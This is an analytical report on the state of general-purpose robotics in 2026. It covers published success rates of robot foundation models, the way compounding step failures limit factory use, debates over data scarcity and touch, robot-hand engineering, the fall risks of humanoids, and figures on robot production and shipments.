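Generalist has published the highest success rates. Its GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. It also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human help, and folded over 200 boxes and 86 T-shirts.

A robot with a true success rate of 99% would have only a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure. Either the real rate is higher, or Generalist showed one of its better runs, or the robot made mistakes and corrected them without help. The block-packing run is stronger evidence because, by a common rule of thumb, 1,800 attempts without a failure put the failure rate below about one in 600. But a run without human help may still include a few badly packed blocks. Generalist also says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

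Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, did worse on a wider range of tasks. Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) lists the success rates DeepMind published, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* gives three of them. The table shows DeepMind's rates beside the other developers' results.

| System | Task | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
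| GEN-1, after an hour of robot data | Folding a box | 99% | Generalist |
| Gemini Robotics 2, five-fingered hand | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% | Utomo |
| Gemini Robotics 2, five-fingered hand | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% | Utomo |
| Gemini Robotics 2, five-fingered hand | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% | Utomo |
| Gemini Robotics 2, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% | Utomo |
| Gemini Robotics 2, whole humanoid | Picking an object off a shelf | 76.3% | Utomo |
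| Gemini Robotics 2, whole humanoid | Picking an object off the floor | 45.7% | Utomo |
| π0.7, on an unfamiliar robot | Folding a shirt | 80% | Ai and colleagues |

The two light-bulb tasks use the same robot and hand. The hand can unscrew a bulb even if its grip is a little crooked, but to screw one in, it has to keep the threads lined up while it turns. Factory assembly involves a lot of work that needs this kind of alignment. Utomo infers from the table that simple grippers are better than complex hands at fine work, but the grippers and hands did different tasks, so the figures can't show whether that is true.

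#### New places, new robots and new tasks

A general-purpose robot has to work outside the place where it was trained. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, on 14 jobs such as tidying objects and wiping up spills. Each job had three to six instructions, and π0.7 followed far more of them than the company's earlier models did. Across all their tests, π0.7 often scored above 90% on familiar tasks, and it scored 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell which tasks are really new, because so large a dataset may contain something similar.

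The shirt-folding result comes from a test of this kind. Ai and colleagues had recorded shirt folding only on small, light arms, and then ran π0.7 on a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms. For comparison, ten of their best human operators, who had never folded a shirt with the industrial arms either, steered them for three attempts each. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%, but with only 30 human attempts, the real gap could easily be ten points in either direction. The operators were also steering a clumsy machine, and a person folding a shirt by hand would rarely fail.

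Longer new tasks still needed human guidance. Ai and colleagues found that cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was too complex for π0.7 to do unaided, but it succeeded when a person gave it spoken-style steps such as "pick up the sweet potato". After the researchers trained the language model on those steps, the robot did about as well without the person.

Robots are also starting to learn tasks from very little data. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), the model attempted each task immediately after receiving a single recording of 3 to 12 seconds. Its success rate averaged 59% across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet, and rose to 83% after brief training on five minutes of recordings. Even 83% is far too low for an assembly line, but a robot that learns a new job in minutes removes much of the programming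 cost that has kept robots out of small workshops.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports a similar gain on robots new to the model. On one low-cost arm, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the hours of data per task increased. The previous version of the model reached only 6.7% with the most data. DeepMind lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses.

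#### Speed and work for customers

Generalist's GEN-1 model folds a box in 12.1 seconds, against about 34 seconds for earlier robot models. This is the time from when the robot touches the box to when the fold is complete, so it excludes fetching the box and putting it down. Generalist says the model can work faster than the people who recorded the demonstrations, but gives no time for an experienced packer. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) acknowledges that DeepMind's humanoids need to move faster and that human-level dexterity is still a goal.

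Working for paying customers is a harder test for robots than a laboratory, because they must handle whatever the customer sends. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, reports a full shift with 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the robot gets stuck. If that figure is a share of working time, staff helped for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after up to 28 robots in principle, but fewer if several needed help at once. Weave, which folds laundry for a San Francisco laundromat, found that adding its own recordings to the model's early training halved the number of times its staff had to intervene. Both companies sell robots and so have reasons to choose flattering figures.

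#### Measured results and videos

Many well-known robot feats have been shown without a success rate. DeepMind showed that a humanoid could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and place it in a bin on a low shelf, but not how many attempts it took. According to Utomo, the American company Figure has shown a robot loading a dishwasher for four minutes without giving a success rate, and Tesla has published no success rates for its humanoid. Short clips are especially weak evidence because an editor can cut out the failures.

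Even the measured results come mostly from the developers' own tests. Utomo quotes an anonymous developer of such models who says nearly every system now scores about 95% on the popular shared benchmarks, so companies write their own. This makes different companies' percentages hard to compare. The gap between 99% on boxes and 36% on bulbs may come more from the tasks than from the models.

### Why 99% can be too low

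A factory job usually consists of many steps, and a failure at any one of them can ruin the job. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. In a 20-step job, every step succeeds about 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable, and about 98% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
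|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Building a robot takes hundreds of steps, so a robot that looks impressive in a kitchen may be far from ready to build another one, as the table shows. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine out of every ten failures, and the remaining failures tend to be the cases that appear least often in the training data.

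Robots can improve on these odds by noticing a failure and trying again. If each attempt at a step succeeded 99% of the time, and a robot noticed every failure and could retry each step once, it would complete all twenty steps 99.8% of the time. Recovering from failures is a large part of what GEN-1 does well. It can put down a washer that has slipped and grip it again, or use its other hand.

Retrying works only if the robot notices the failure and has not broken anything. Utomo reports that DeepMind's planning model is right 87.7% of the time when it judges from images whether a task has succeeded. A robot that missed one failure in eight and could retry each step once would complete a twenty-step task about 97% of the time, compared with 82% without retries. Better checking may therefore be a cheaper way to reach factory reliability than better hands. A snapped clip or a stripped thread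 would still need a new part.

### How scarce is physical data?

Sceptics argue that robots lag behind language models because they have no training data comparable to the internet. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, quoted in Scientific American, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than the largest language models. By this account, text is a small part of what a person learns from, and it is poorly suited to teaching physical tasks such as making a bed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who particularly stresses the lack of data about touch, predicted in September 2025 that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

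LeCun's figure compares a child with a chatbot, so it does not measure how far behind robots are. As a rough estimate of that gap, if a language model trains on 10 trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 million hours to read them, roughly 1,300 times the half million hours in Generalist's collection.

But the size of the data gap depends heavily on how it is measured, and in bytes the robot data is larger. Ten trillion words take up about 60 terabytes, while Generalist says it handles petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of recordings. Most of those bytes are video in which little changes from one frame to the next, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn.

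The comparison with a child is also a problem for the sceptics. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 17,500 hours of experience by age four. Generalist has nearly 30 times as much, yet its robots are less adaptable than a four-year-old. That suggests robots are held back partly by how inefficiently they learn. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, similarly notes in The Next Web that people adjust after one or two mistakes.

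Companies could also buy much of the missing data. If 10,000 people wore recording devices at work for a year, they would produce about 20 million hours, 40 times Generalist's collection. At $20 an hour they would earn $400 million, and the cost would be lower if they were already doing useful work. Collecting all 670 million hours would cost around $13 billion at the same wage. Robots also produce data as they work, and Ultra feeds the recordings from its warehouses back into training. A shortage that money can fix in a few years would delay capable robots much less than one that needs a new scientific idea. But extra hours of the same few tasks would help less. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20%.

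### Would general AI bring capable robots with it?

The shortage would matter less if Binder is right that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He says the methods that worked for language and vision are already working for robots. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones, and the same kind of training on recordings of teleoperators produces finer control.

The claim about remote jobs is close to true by definition. The staff who rescue Ultra's robots are remote workers, so an AI that could do all remote work could steer the robots itself. But this leaves open when AI will be able to do all remote work. If physical skill is hard to learn, an AI might do nearly every office job years before it could do a teleoperator's, and the sceptics would say that it could not yet do all remote work. Binder's argument is about what happens once AI can do all of it,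 and gives no reason to think that AI would learn to handle objects at the same time as it learns office work.

His evidence that the methods carry over is stronger than his evidence that the knowledge does. π0.7 benefits from general knowledge, because its language component had already learned from web text and images and its image generator came from a general image model. In one test, Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though its training data contained only the reverse task. The generated images were critical to its success. But Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical recordings and got the most reliable results of the year. That supports the idea that scaling up data and computing power works for robots as it did for language, but it does not suggest that a model trained on all available text would need much less physical practice.

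General-purpose models are already good at understanding physical scenes. The Chinese company DeepCybo reports in *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) that its specialised model averaged 72.5 across 28 tests of this ability, about the same as OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. But these tests consist of questions about a scene, and don't measure how well a model can move a hand. For movement, DeepCybo shows only examples.

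One of DeepMind's experiments comes closer to separating understanding from control. The planning model gave instructions either to a person steering a robot or to a robot control model. According to Utomo's figures, tasks succeeded 74% of the time with the person and 60% with the control model. With the planning model released in April, the success rates were 63.6% and 48.6%.

Better planning therefore seems to have raised the robot's success by about 11 points in four months, which supports Binder. But the gap between the person and the control model narrowed only from 15 points to 14, which supports the sceptics. This is one set of tests, and DeepMind may also have changed the control model.

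A fairer experiment would keep the robot, the tasks and the robot data fixed, and change only the underlying general model. If each new generation of language model raised success at screwing in a bulb without more recordings of hands, Binder would be largely right. If success rose only when developers added recordings, capable robots would not arrive until developers had collected enough data. The comparison between DeepMind's two on-device models can't distinguish these possibilities, because the newer one may have learned from more robot data before the test began.

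The most direct test of Binder's claim would be to give a general AI system the same camera images and controls as Ultra's remote staff, then measure how many stuck robots it rescued and how quickly. If it could do the job after the same short training that a new employee gets, that would suggest that the remaining obstacles are the robots' bodies and how fast factories can build them. If it needed thousands of hours of practice, that would be evidence against the claim.

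## Hands, touch and safety as limits on robots

An AI that could steer robots as well as a trained person would still be limited by the robots' bodies. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks makes the best-known argument that today's humanoids fall short in both body and training. His research group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later sold thousands of robots to factories. He now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes for investment with the humanoid companies he criticises.

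### What touch adds to skill

Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher who studies touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

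The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Muscles and tendons also sense how far they have stretched and how hard they are pulling. A camera records none of this, and the fingers often block its view of the point of contact.

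Brooks then argues that machine learning worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Image systems had a built-in structure, modelled on the visual part of the brain, that let them recognise a shape wherever it appeared. Language models break text into common pieces of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He concludes that Figure and Tesla, which were training humanoids on videos of people at work, were collecting the wrong data.

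He also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical robot learns a rule that turns its current sensor readings into its next movement, while people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

This is the reasoning behind his ten-year forecast that humanoids with even minimal dexterity will not be used profitably until after September 2035. He expects years of research before solid laboratory demonstrations, and more years before useful products.

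The comparison with speech, images and text is suggestive, but it rests on three cases. Many newer image models have dropped most of the built-in structure and learn it from larger datasets instead. The objection about planning has also become somewhat weaker since 2025, because Physical Intelligence's π0.7 already plans its steps, although without touch.

### Working without touch

The match videos also support a more hopeful reading. A roboticist who commented on Brooks's essay pointed out that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. He expected her to do about as well as before with practice. He agreed with Brooks about humanoids in general, but said his own robot hands handle objects reliably without sensors because their soft material adapts to the object. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a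 sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing demands, and that nobody without touch could reach into an opaque bag and pull out the right object.

Binder gives the different example of amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The hook has no sense of touch, although its wearer feels some of the cable's pull through the shoulder and often has a healthy hand to help. The remote manipulators that handle radioactive material also pass some force back to the operator. Robotic surgery supports Binder's case better, because surgeons stitched tissue for years through robots that gave them almost no feeling of touch, and judged the tension by watching the thread. But a person was in control every time, so these examples don't show whether software can do the same.

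In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, proposed 15 household tasks to test the software of humanoids, graded bronze, silver and gold. Brooks cited them as things any eight-year-old can do. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more, but in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says robots did almost all the tasks within three months. Physical Intelligence alone completed 11, using simple grippers and cameras but no force sensors. One robot picked up a key from a table and used it in a lock, and another spread peanut butter on bread.

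Holson had thought both tasks would need a sense of force. He attributes the success to a wrist camera that sits close enough to the fingers to see their rubber pads and the object deform. When the knife presses on the bread, the robot can judge the force by seeing the bread squash.

The robots were still unreliable, with an average success rate of 52% in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), after less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Holson's rules also let robots take ten times as long as a person. Two of the gold tasks were physically impossible for the robot, however good its software. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

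These results weaken the claim that such tasks require touch sensors. They are less relevant to Brooks's main criticism, which was of learning from videos of people, because Physical Intelligence trained its robots by teleoperation. In a reply to a reader, Brooks confirmed that he was objecting to the camera-only approach of Tesla and Figure and did not oppose other sensors.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Benjie Holson compares current robots to a three-year-old with a computer's patience, and sets harder tasks such as hammering in a nail and putting a cover on a duvet. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

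### Inside a robot hand

Engineers describe a hand by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways its joints can move. Detailed models of the human hand have 20 to 25, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025). A robot hand with that many needs at least 20 motors if each degree of freedom has its own. Some designers put the motors at the joints. Others put them in the palm and move the fingers with rigid rods, or in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, like tendons. *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025) favours rods over cables for durability and easier maintenance. Cables leave more room in the hand, but they rub against their guides and can go slack.

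Designers can also use fewer motors by linking joints that usually move together, such as the last two joints of a finger. The same report describes a commercial hand, Dexcel's Apex, with 21 degrees of freedom but only 16 independent motions.

More joints help robot hands grasp objects. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a Xiaomi study of 1,827 factory procedures, in which hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15–38% higher rates of stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15. The gains shrank beyond 23. But the study covered existing factory procedures, and a factory designed for robots might need hands with fewer joints.

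#### Strength against size

Strength is harder to fit into a hand than joints. Suppose a finger 8 centimetres long has to press with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag. The knuckle needs a torque, or turning force, of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 newton-metres. A motor small enough for the hand might produce 0.02, so it needs gears with a ratio of 80 to 1, even before friction. The gears make the finger 80 times slower than the motor and multiply the motor's resistance to being pushed by the square of the ratio, or 6,400. The finger therefore hardly gives way when it hits a table, and the shock goes into the gear teeth. Lower gear ratios make a hand gentler and tougher, but weaker.

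Published figures reflect this trade-off. One open-source hand in the same survey has 16 degrees of freedom and can perform all 33 standard types of grasp, but its peak fingertip force averages 2.14 newtons, enough to support about 220 grams. The hand in *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) has 17 joints, 12 of them driven, and a maximum grip of 25 newtons, while an adult can usually squeeze with a few hundred.

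Buyers can't easily compare robot hands because the joint, force, weight and price figures collected in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) all come from the manufacturers, with no independent measurements. The survey found six different measurements called "fingertip force".

#### Heat, touch sensors and wear

Motors also get hot when they hold something still. Their torque is proportional to the current, but the heat rises with the square of the current, so holding an object twice as hard produces four times the heat. *ORCA* (2025) added fans to its robot hand for this reason.

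Touch sensors may be the most fragile part of a robot hand. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes an endurance run in which the silicone skin on two fingertips deteriorated after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires on three fingertips snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. A worker who picks up something every four seconds makes 7,200 grasps in an eight-hour shift, so at that pace these sensors would fail on the first day. This gives developers a reason to rely on cameras, even if Brooks is right about how much touch matters.

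Few developers of robot hands publish how many hours the hands run between failures. Most report a short test in which nothing failed, as *ORCA*, *MIDAS Hand* (2026) and *PHD-Hand* (2026) do.

| Hand | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ORCA* | 2,250 grasps of a soft toy in 2.5 hours | No breakdown |
| *MIDAS Hand* | 5,143 grasps in 2 hours | Finger positions stayed accurate; motors settled at about 49 °C |
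| *PHD-Hand* | About 200 hours on one prototype, at most 2 hours at a time | No failure rate given |

At one grasp every four seconds, the 5,143 grasps would take less than one shift. By the rule of thumb used earlier for block packing, the failure rate is below about one in 1,700 grasps, so there could still be four failures a shift.

The closest thing to a figure from real work is for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. The Chinese newspaper 时代周报 (Time Weekly), in *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！* (2026), relayed a report that its hands cost over $6,000 each and lasted only six weeks while it trained to sort parcels. Replacing the hands and other worn parts reportedly cost nearly $100,000 per robot a year. These figures are rough, since replacing two hands every six weeks would alone cost about $104,000 a year. At $100,000 a year, replacements would cost about $11 an hour if the robot worked around the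 clock. On a 40-hour week they would cost $48 an hour, nearly twice the top of the US labourers' pay range in the earlier estimate of what AI-directed workers could do. The figures are for an early design made in small numbers, and later hands could last much longer and cost much less.

The rest of the arm can last far longer. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) mentions a Sawyer robot from Brooks's old company that had 35,236 hours on its clock when the robot shut down, about four years of continuous running. By comparison, six weeks is at most about 1,000 hours. The Sawyer's record is for the whole robot and doesn't show how often its owner replaced the gripper, but grippers are simple and cheap to swap.

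Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas humanoid robot a hand with only four fingers. Alberto Rodriguez, a director at the company, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by the journalist Dave Lee (2026) in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*. According to the article, a hand with everything packed into a human-sized space will be fragile or expensive, probably both.

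Brooks doubts that these parts can improve as quickly as chips did. Chips improved as engineers shrank them, but a machine that lifts a box has to be big enough to lift it. He guesses that today's machines may be four times larger than they need to be, which might allow a fourfold cut in price (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). But prices can also fall because factories make more units, and his argument about size does not apply to those savings.

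#### Batteries

Brooks also complained in January 2026 that humanoids run for minutes rather than hours and can't recharge themselves. But by then at least one humanoid, the Walker S2 from the Chinese company UBTECH, could swap its own battery, as Scientific American had reported. A robot that ran for 90 minutes and took five to change its battery would be available about 95% of the time. In a factory, the main effect of short battery life is therefore the cost of spare batteries and chargers. Short battery life matters more outdoors or on a building site, and doesn't matter for an arm plugged into the wall.

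### Why a walking robot is dangerous up close

People walk with springy legs that store energy in the tendons and return it at the next step. Most humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors. When one starts to tip, its controller drives the legs hard to regain balance, and the feet then push the extra energy into the ground over the next few steps. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs are already moving fast and may hit anyone nearby. A reader suggested cutting the power as soon as the robot starts to fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would keep the energy they already had, like a falling axe.

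The danger rises steeply with size. Making a robot *s* times larger in every direction multiplies its mass by *s*³. A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, so its leg carries eight times the energy when it swings at the same speed. Brooks uses this eightfold figure to explain why people feel safe beside half-size humanoids but should not feel safe beside full-size ones. The energy may grow more than eightfold, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, or *s*², so a larger robot needs proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

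The energy released when a robot falls grows even faster than its mass. This energy is the mass times gravity times the height the robot's centre of mass drops. If the robot's proportions stay the same, mass grows by *s*³ and height by *s*, so the energy grows by *s*⁴, or 16 times for a robot twice as tall. For example, a 90-centimetre robot that weighs 10 kilograms would release about 44 joules if its centre of mass fell 45 centimetres. A 1.8-metre version would weigh 80 kilograms and release about 700 joules, as much as a bowling ball dropped from ten metres.

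Brooks therefore advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. He does not calculate the distance, but it is sensible, because a 1.8-metre robot that falls with an arm stretched out can reach more than 2 metres, and it may stumble before falling.

Manufacturers can avoid part of this problem by making tall robots lighter. A 1.8-metre robot that weighed 40 kilograms would release half as much energy when it fell as one that weighed 80. Brooks notes that many companies have moved to lighter machines, which are weaker. A light robot can't carry much or hold up an elderly person who is about to fall, although care at home is one of the main uses its makers advertise.

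Ordinary safety equipment doesn't suit robots that have to balance either. Industrial robots must have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but pressing it may make a walking robot fall over. The arms of Rethink's robots could drop onto a person when the power went off, so its engineers built a circuit that made the motors act as brakes. Brooks thinks something similar might be possible for falling humanoids, but nobody has invented it.

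Replying to the essay, a reader from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, said that regulators already accept robots working in a fenced area. He called a plan to let humanoids out of the fence within 24 months, or around the end of 2027, conservative. Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative until they are not. Holson prefers to put the arms and head on a wheeled base, because a humanoid that loses power falls, while a wheeled robot mostly stops.

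### Brooks's later forecasts and the events of 2026

In January 2026 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism. The forecast about hands is hard to test, because he accepts that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. He made a more precise forecast in 2018, when he wrote that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and he hoped by 2040. He kept those dates in his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

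That review also covers robots that physically help elderly people and robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house. He had predicted that neither would arrive before 2028, and he judged himself right ahead of that date because he knew of no solid demonstration of even one task in elderly care. He thinks robots that can navigate a cluttered home with steps are also behind the schedule he predicted in 2018.

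The year's evidence supported both sides. In September, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Tesla had raised Optimus production about tenfold within months but was struggling with the hands on its production lines. In October, Lee quoted IEEE Spectrum's judgment that human-sized hands were good only for research and demonstrations for now. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, reports that Tesla is still aiming for 20,000 robots a week.

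Robots now pack orders and fold laundry for paying customers. This is the closest thing to a counterexample to the ten-year forecast, but the forecast covers only humanoids, remote staff still help the robots when they get stuck, and having customers doesn't mean making a profit. The head of Weave, the laundry company, was cautious at the end of 2025. In a Wall Street Journal article that Brooks quotes, he compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a failed handheld computer from the 1990s.

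In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks gives a general reason for his long timelines. He argues that new ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, that even software then takes about twenty years to spread, and that hardware takes longer. He attended a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 the leading American company was licensed to run only about 4,000 such cars in San Francisco. This is useful evidence about how human engineers have worked, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI does most of the engineering. Even in that world, machines would still need to be tested on real roads and in real homes.

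### Which limits apply only to humanoids

Brooks still expects plenty of "humanoid" robots within fifteen years, but he thinks the meaning of the word will change. He predicts that they will first get wheels for feet. Later versions will have one, two or three arms, often with two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and some will have eyes in their hands. Many will be built for particular jobs. A factory could use such machines just as well as ones that look like people, so several of his objections matter less for an industrial explosion than for the companies he criticises.

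| Limit | Which robots it affects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous falls | Walking robots | Wheels or a fixed base remove the need to balance |
| Short battery life | Mobile robots | Fixed machines can use mains power |
| Worn-out fingers | Robots with many-jointed hands | Grippers have fewer parts and are easy to replace |
| Parts the camera can't see | Any general-purpose robot | Some jobs need touch or a redesigned product |
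| Poor data from videos of people | Any robot trained mainly that way | The video lacks forces, whatever the robot's shape |

Binder would go further and change the work itself. Production needs skilled hands today because people designed it for workers who have hands. An electric screwdriver has a handle and a trigger for human fingers, but a robot could have the screwdriver bolted to its arm. Brooks's own account of suction cups supports this. Companies that ship goods have chosen bags that suction cups can grip without tearing, and Brooks describes the packaging and the grippers as evolving together. In his January scorecard he reports that suction cups have become much better than jointed hands at picking objects from jumbled piles, and suggests that the new dexterity may turn out to be special-purpose.

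Brooks and Binder agree that copying the human hand is often unnecessary. They disagree about how much machines without one could do, and how soon. Designing a different tool for every job would make progress slow, and each machine would pay off only where one job is large enough. Binder assumes AI that can do engineers' work, which would make new tools much cheaper to design, although someone would still have to build and test each one. A robot arm that changes its own tools could do many jobs in a single factory.

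Redesigning products for robots works best when both the product and the factory are new. A manufacturer can move an electrical connector to the outside of a machine, where a camera can see it, and replace loose wires with a rigid board. Manufacturers can't do this for the hundreds of millions of vehicles, pumps and buildings that already exist, and mechanics often work on them by feel, with one arm behind an engine. The first robot factories would also have to use existing equipment and suppliers, so human workers would probably stay longest in maintenance and repair.

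## How quickly robots can be manufactured

Even if engineers solved the problems of hands, reliability and safety, manufacturers would still have to build general-purpose robots in very large numbers. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
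|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière call this much more speculative than their other extrapolations, partly because the starting point is so small. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. The American company Figure, for example, reports that its factory went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. That is a doubling about every 26 days, which no factory could sustain for long. Today's humanoids also can't do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or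 publicity, and demand from factories may be different.

The trend is still some evidence, because humanoid makers have grown this fast without highly automated production lines or a well-developed supply chain. Denain and Rivière trust the ten-month doubling for four-legged robots more. Customers use these robots for inspection and security, and Chinese makers sell the simplest models for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges.

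### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Humanoid robot shipments kept growing at about the same pace in 2026, although the counts differ widely. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide shipments in the first half of the year at over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its competitor IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

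The highest figure is over 40,000, again for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, trace it to a report by the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, an industry body. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the report did not disclose how it counted shipments.

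The difference can't come only from counting robots at different stages of a sale. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so the highest figure is only 10% above the lowest. Counterpoint and IDC already use broad definitions that include small robots and some on wheels. Counterpoint's figure is the better guide because it comes with a breakdown by maker, with about 9,700 from AgiBot and over 7,000 from Unitree. Even the breakdown is uncertain, since TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a Smart Analytics Global figure of only 8,400 for AgiBot.

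Many humanoid robots are too small to take over a factory worker's job. Of the roughly 5,200 AgiBot humanoids in IDC's figures for 2025, only 1,300 were full-size (CGTN, 2026).

Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026, about three times the 2025 total. At that rate, shipments double in a little over seven months, slightly slower than the earlier trend.

### What buyers use the robots for

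Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance work, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots, and their share had risen from a low level. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put performances, education, data collection and guided tours at over 85% of 2025 shipments.

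Smart Analytics Global gives a more favorable estimate, with industrial and commercial uses making up over 70% of shipments, according to TechRepublic. "Commercial" may include robots that companies hire to dance at events or greet visitors, which would explain much of the difference from Counterpoint's estimate.

Some buyers want robots to collect data that will help make later robots useful. UBTECH (2025) announced that its second-largest order of that year, worth 159 million yuan, was for a data collection centre. That was about a fifth of the 800 million yuan of orders it had received since the start of the year. Such orders are a sensible investment if the data leads to capable robots, but they don't show that a factory gains from owning a humanoid today.

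Factories hesitate to buy humanoid robots, perhaps because the robots are still slow and expensive. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a note from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan including services, or roughly $106,000 each. If one robot lasts three years and works 16 hours a day at half a person's pace, it does about 8,800 hours' worth of human work, at about $12 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision. That is just below the bottom of the US labourers' pay range and well above what most Chinese factory workers earn. Chinese customers made up over 85% of demand in the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count.

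Buyers of robot arms usually install them soon after buying them, so annual installations roughly indicate how many are made. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 factory installations in 2025, up 11%. China installed 354,000 of them. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that about 254,000 of those went to the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries.

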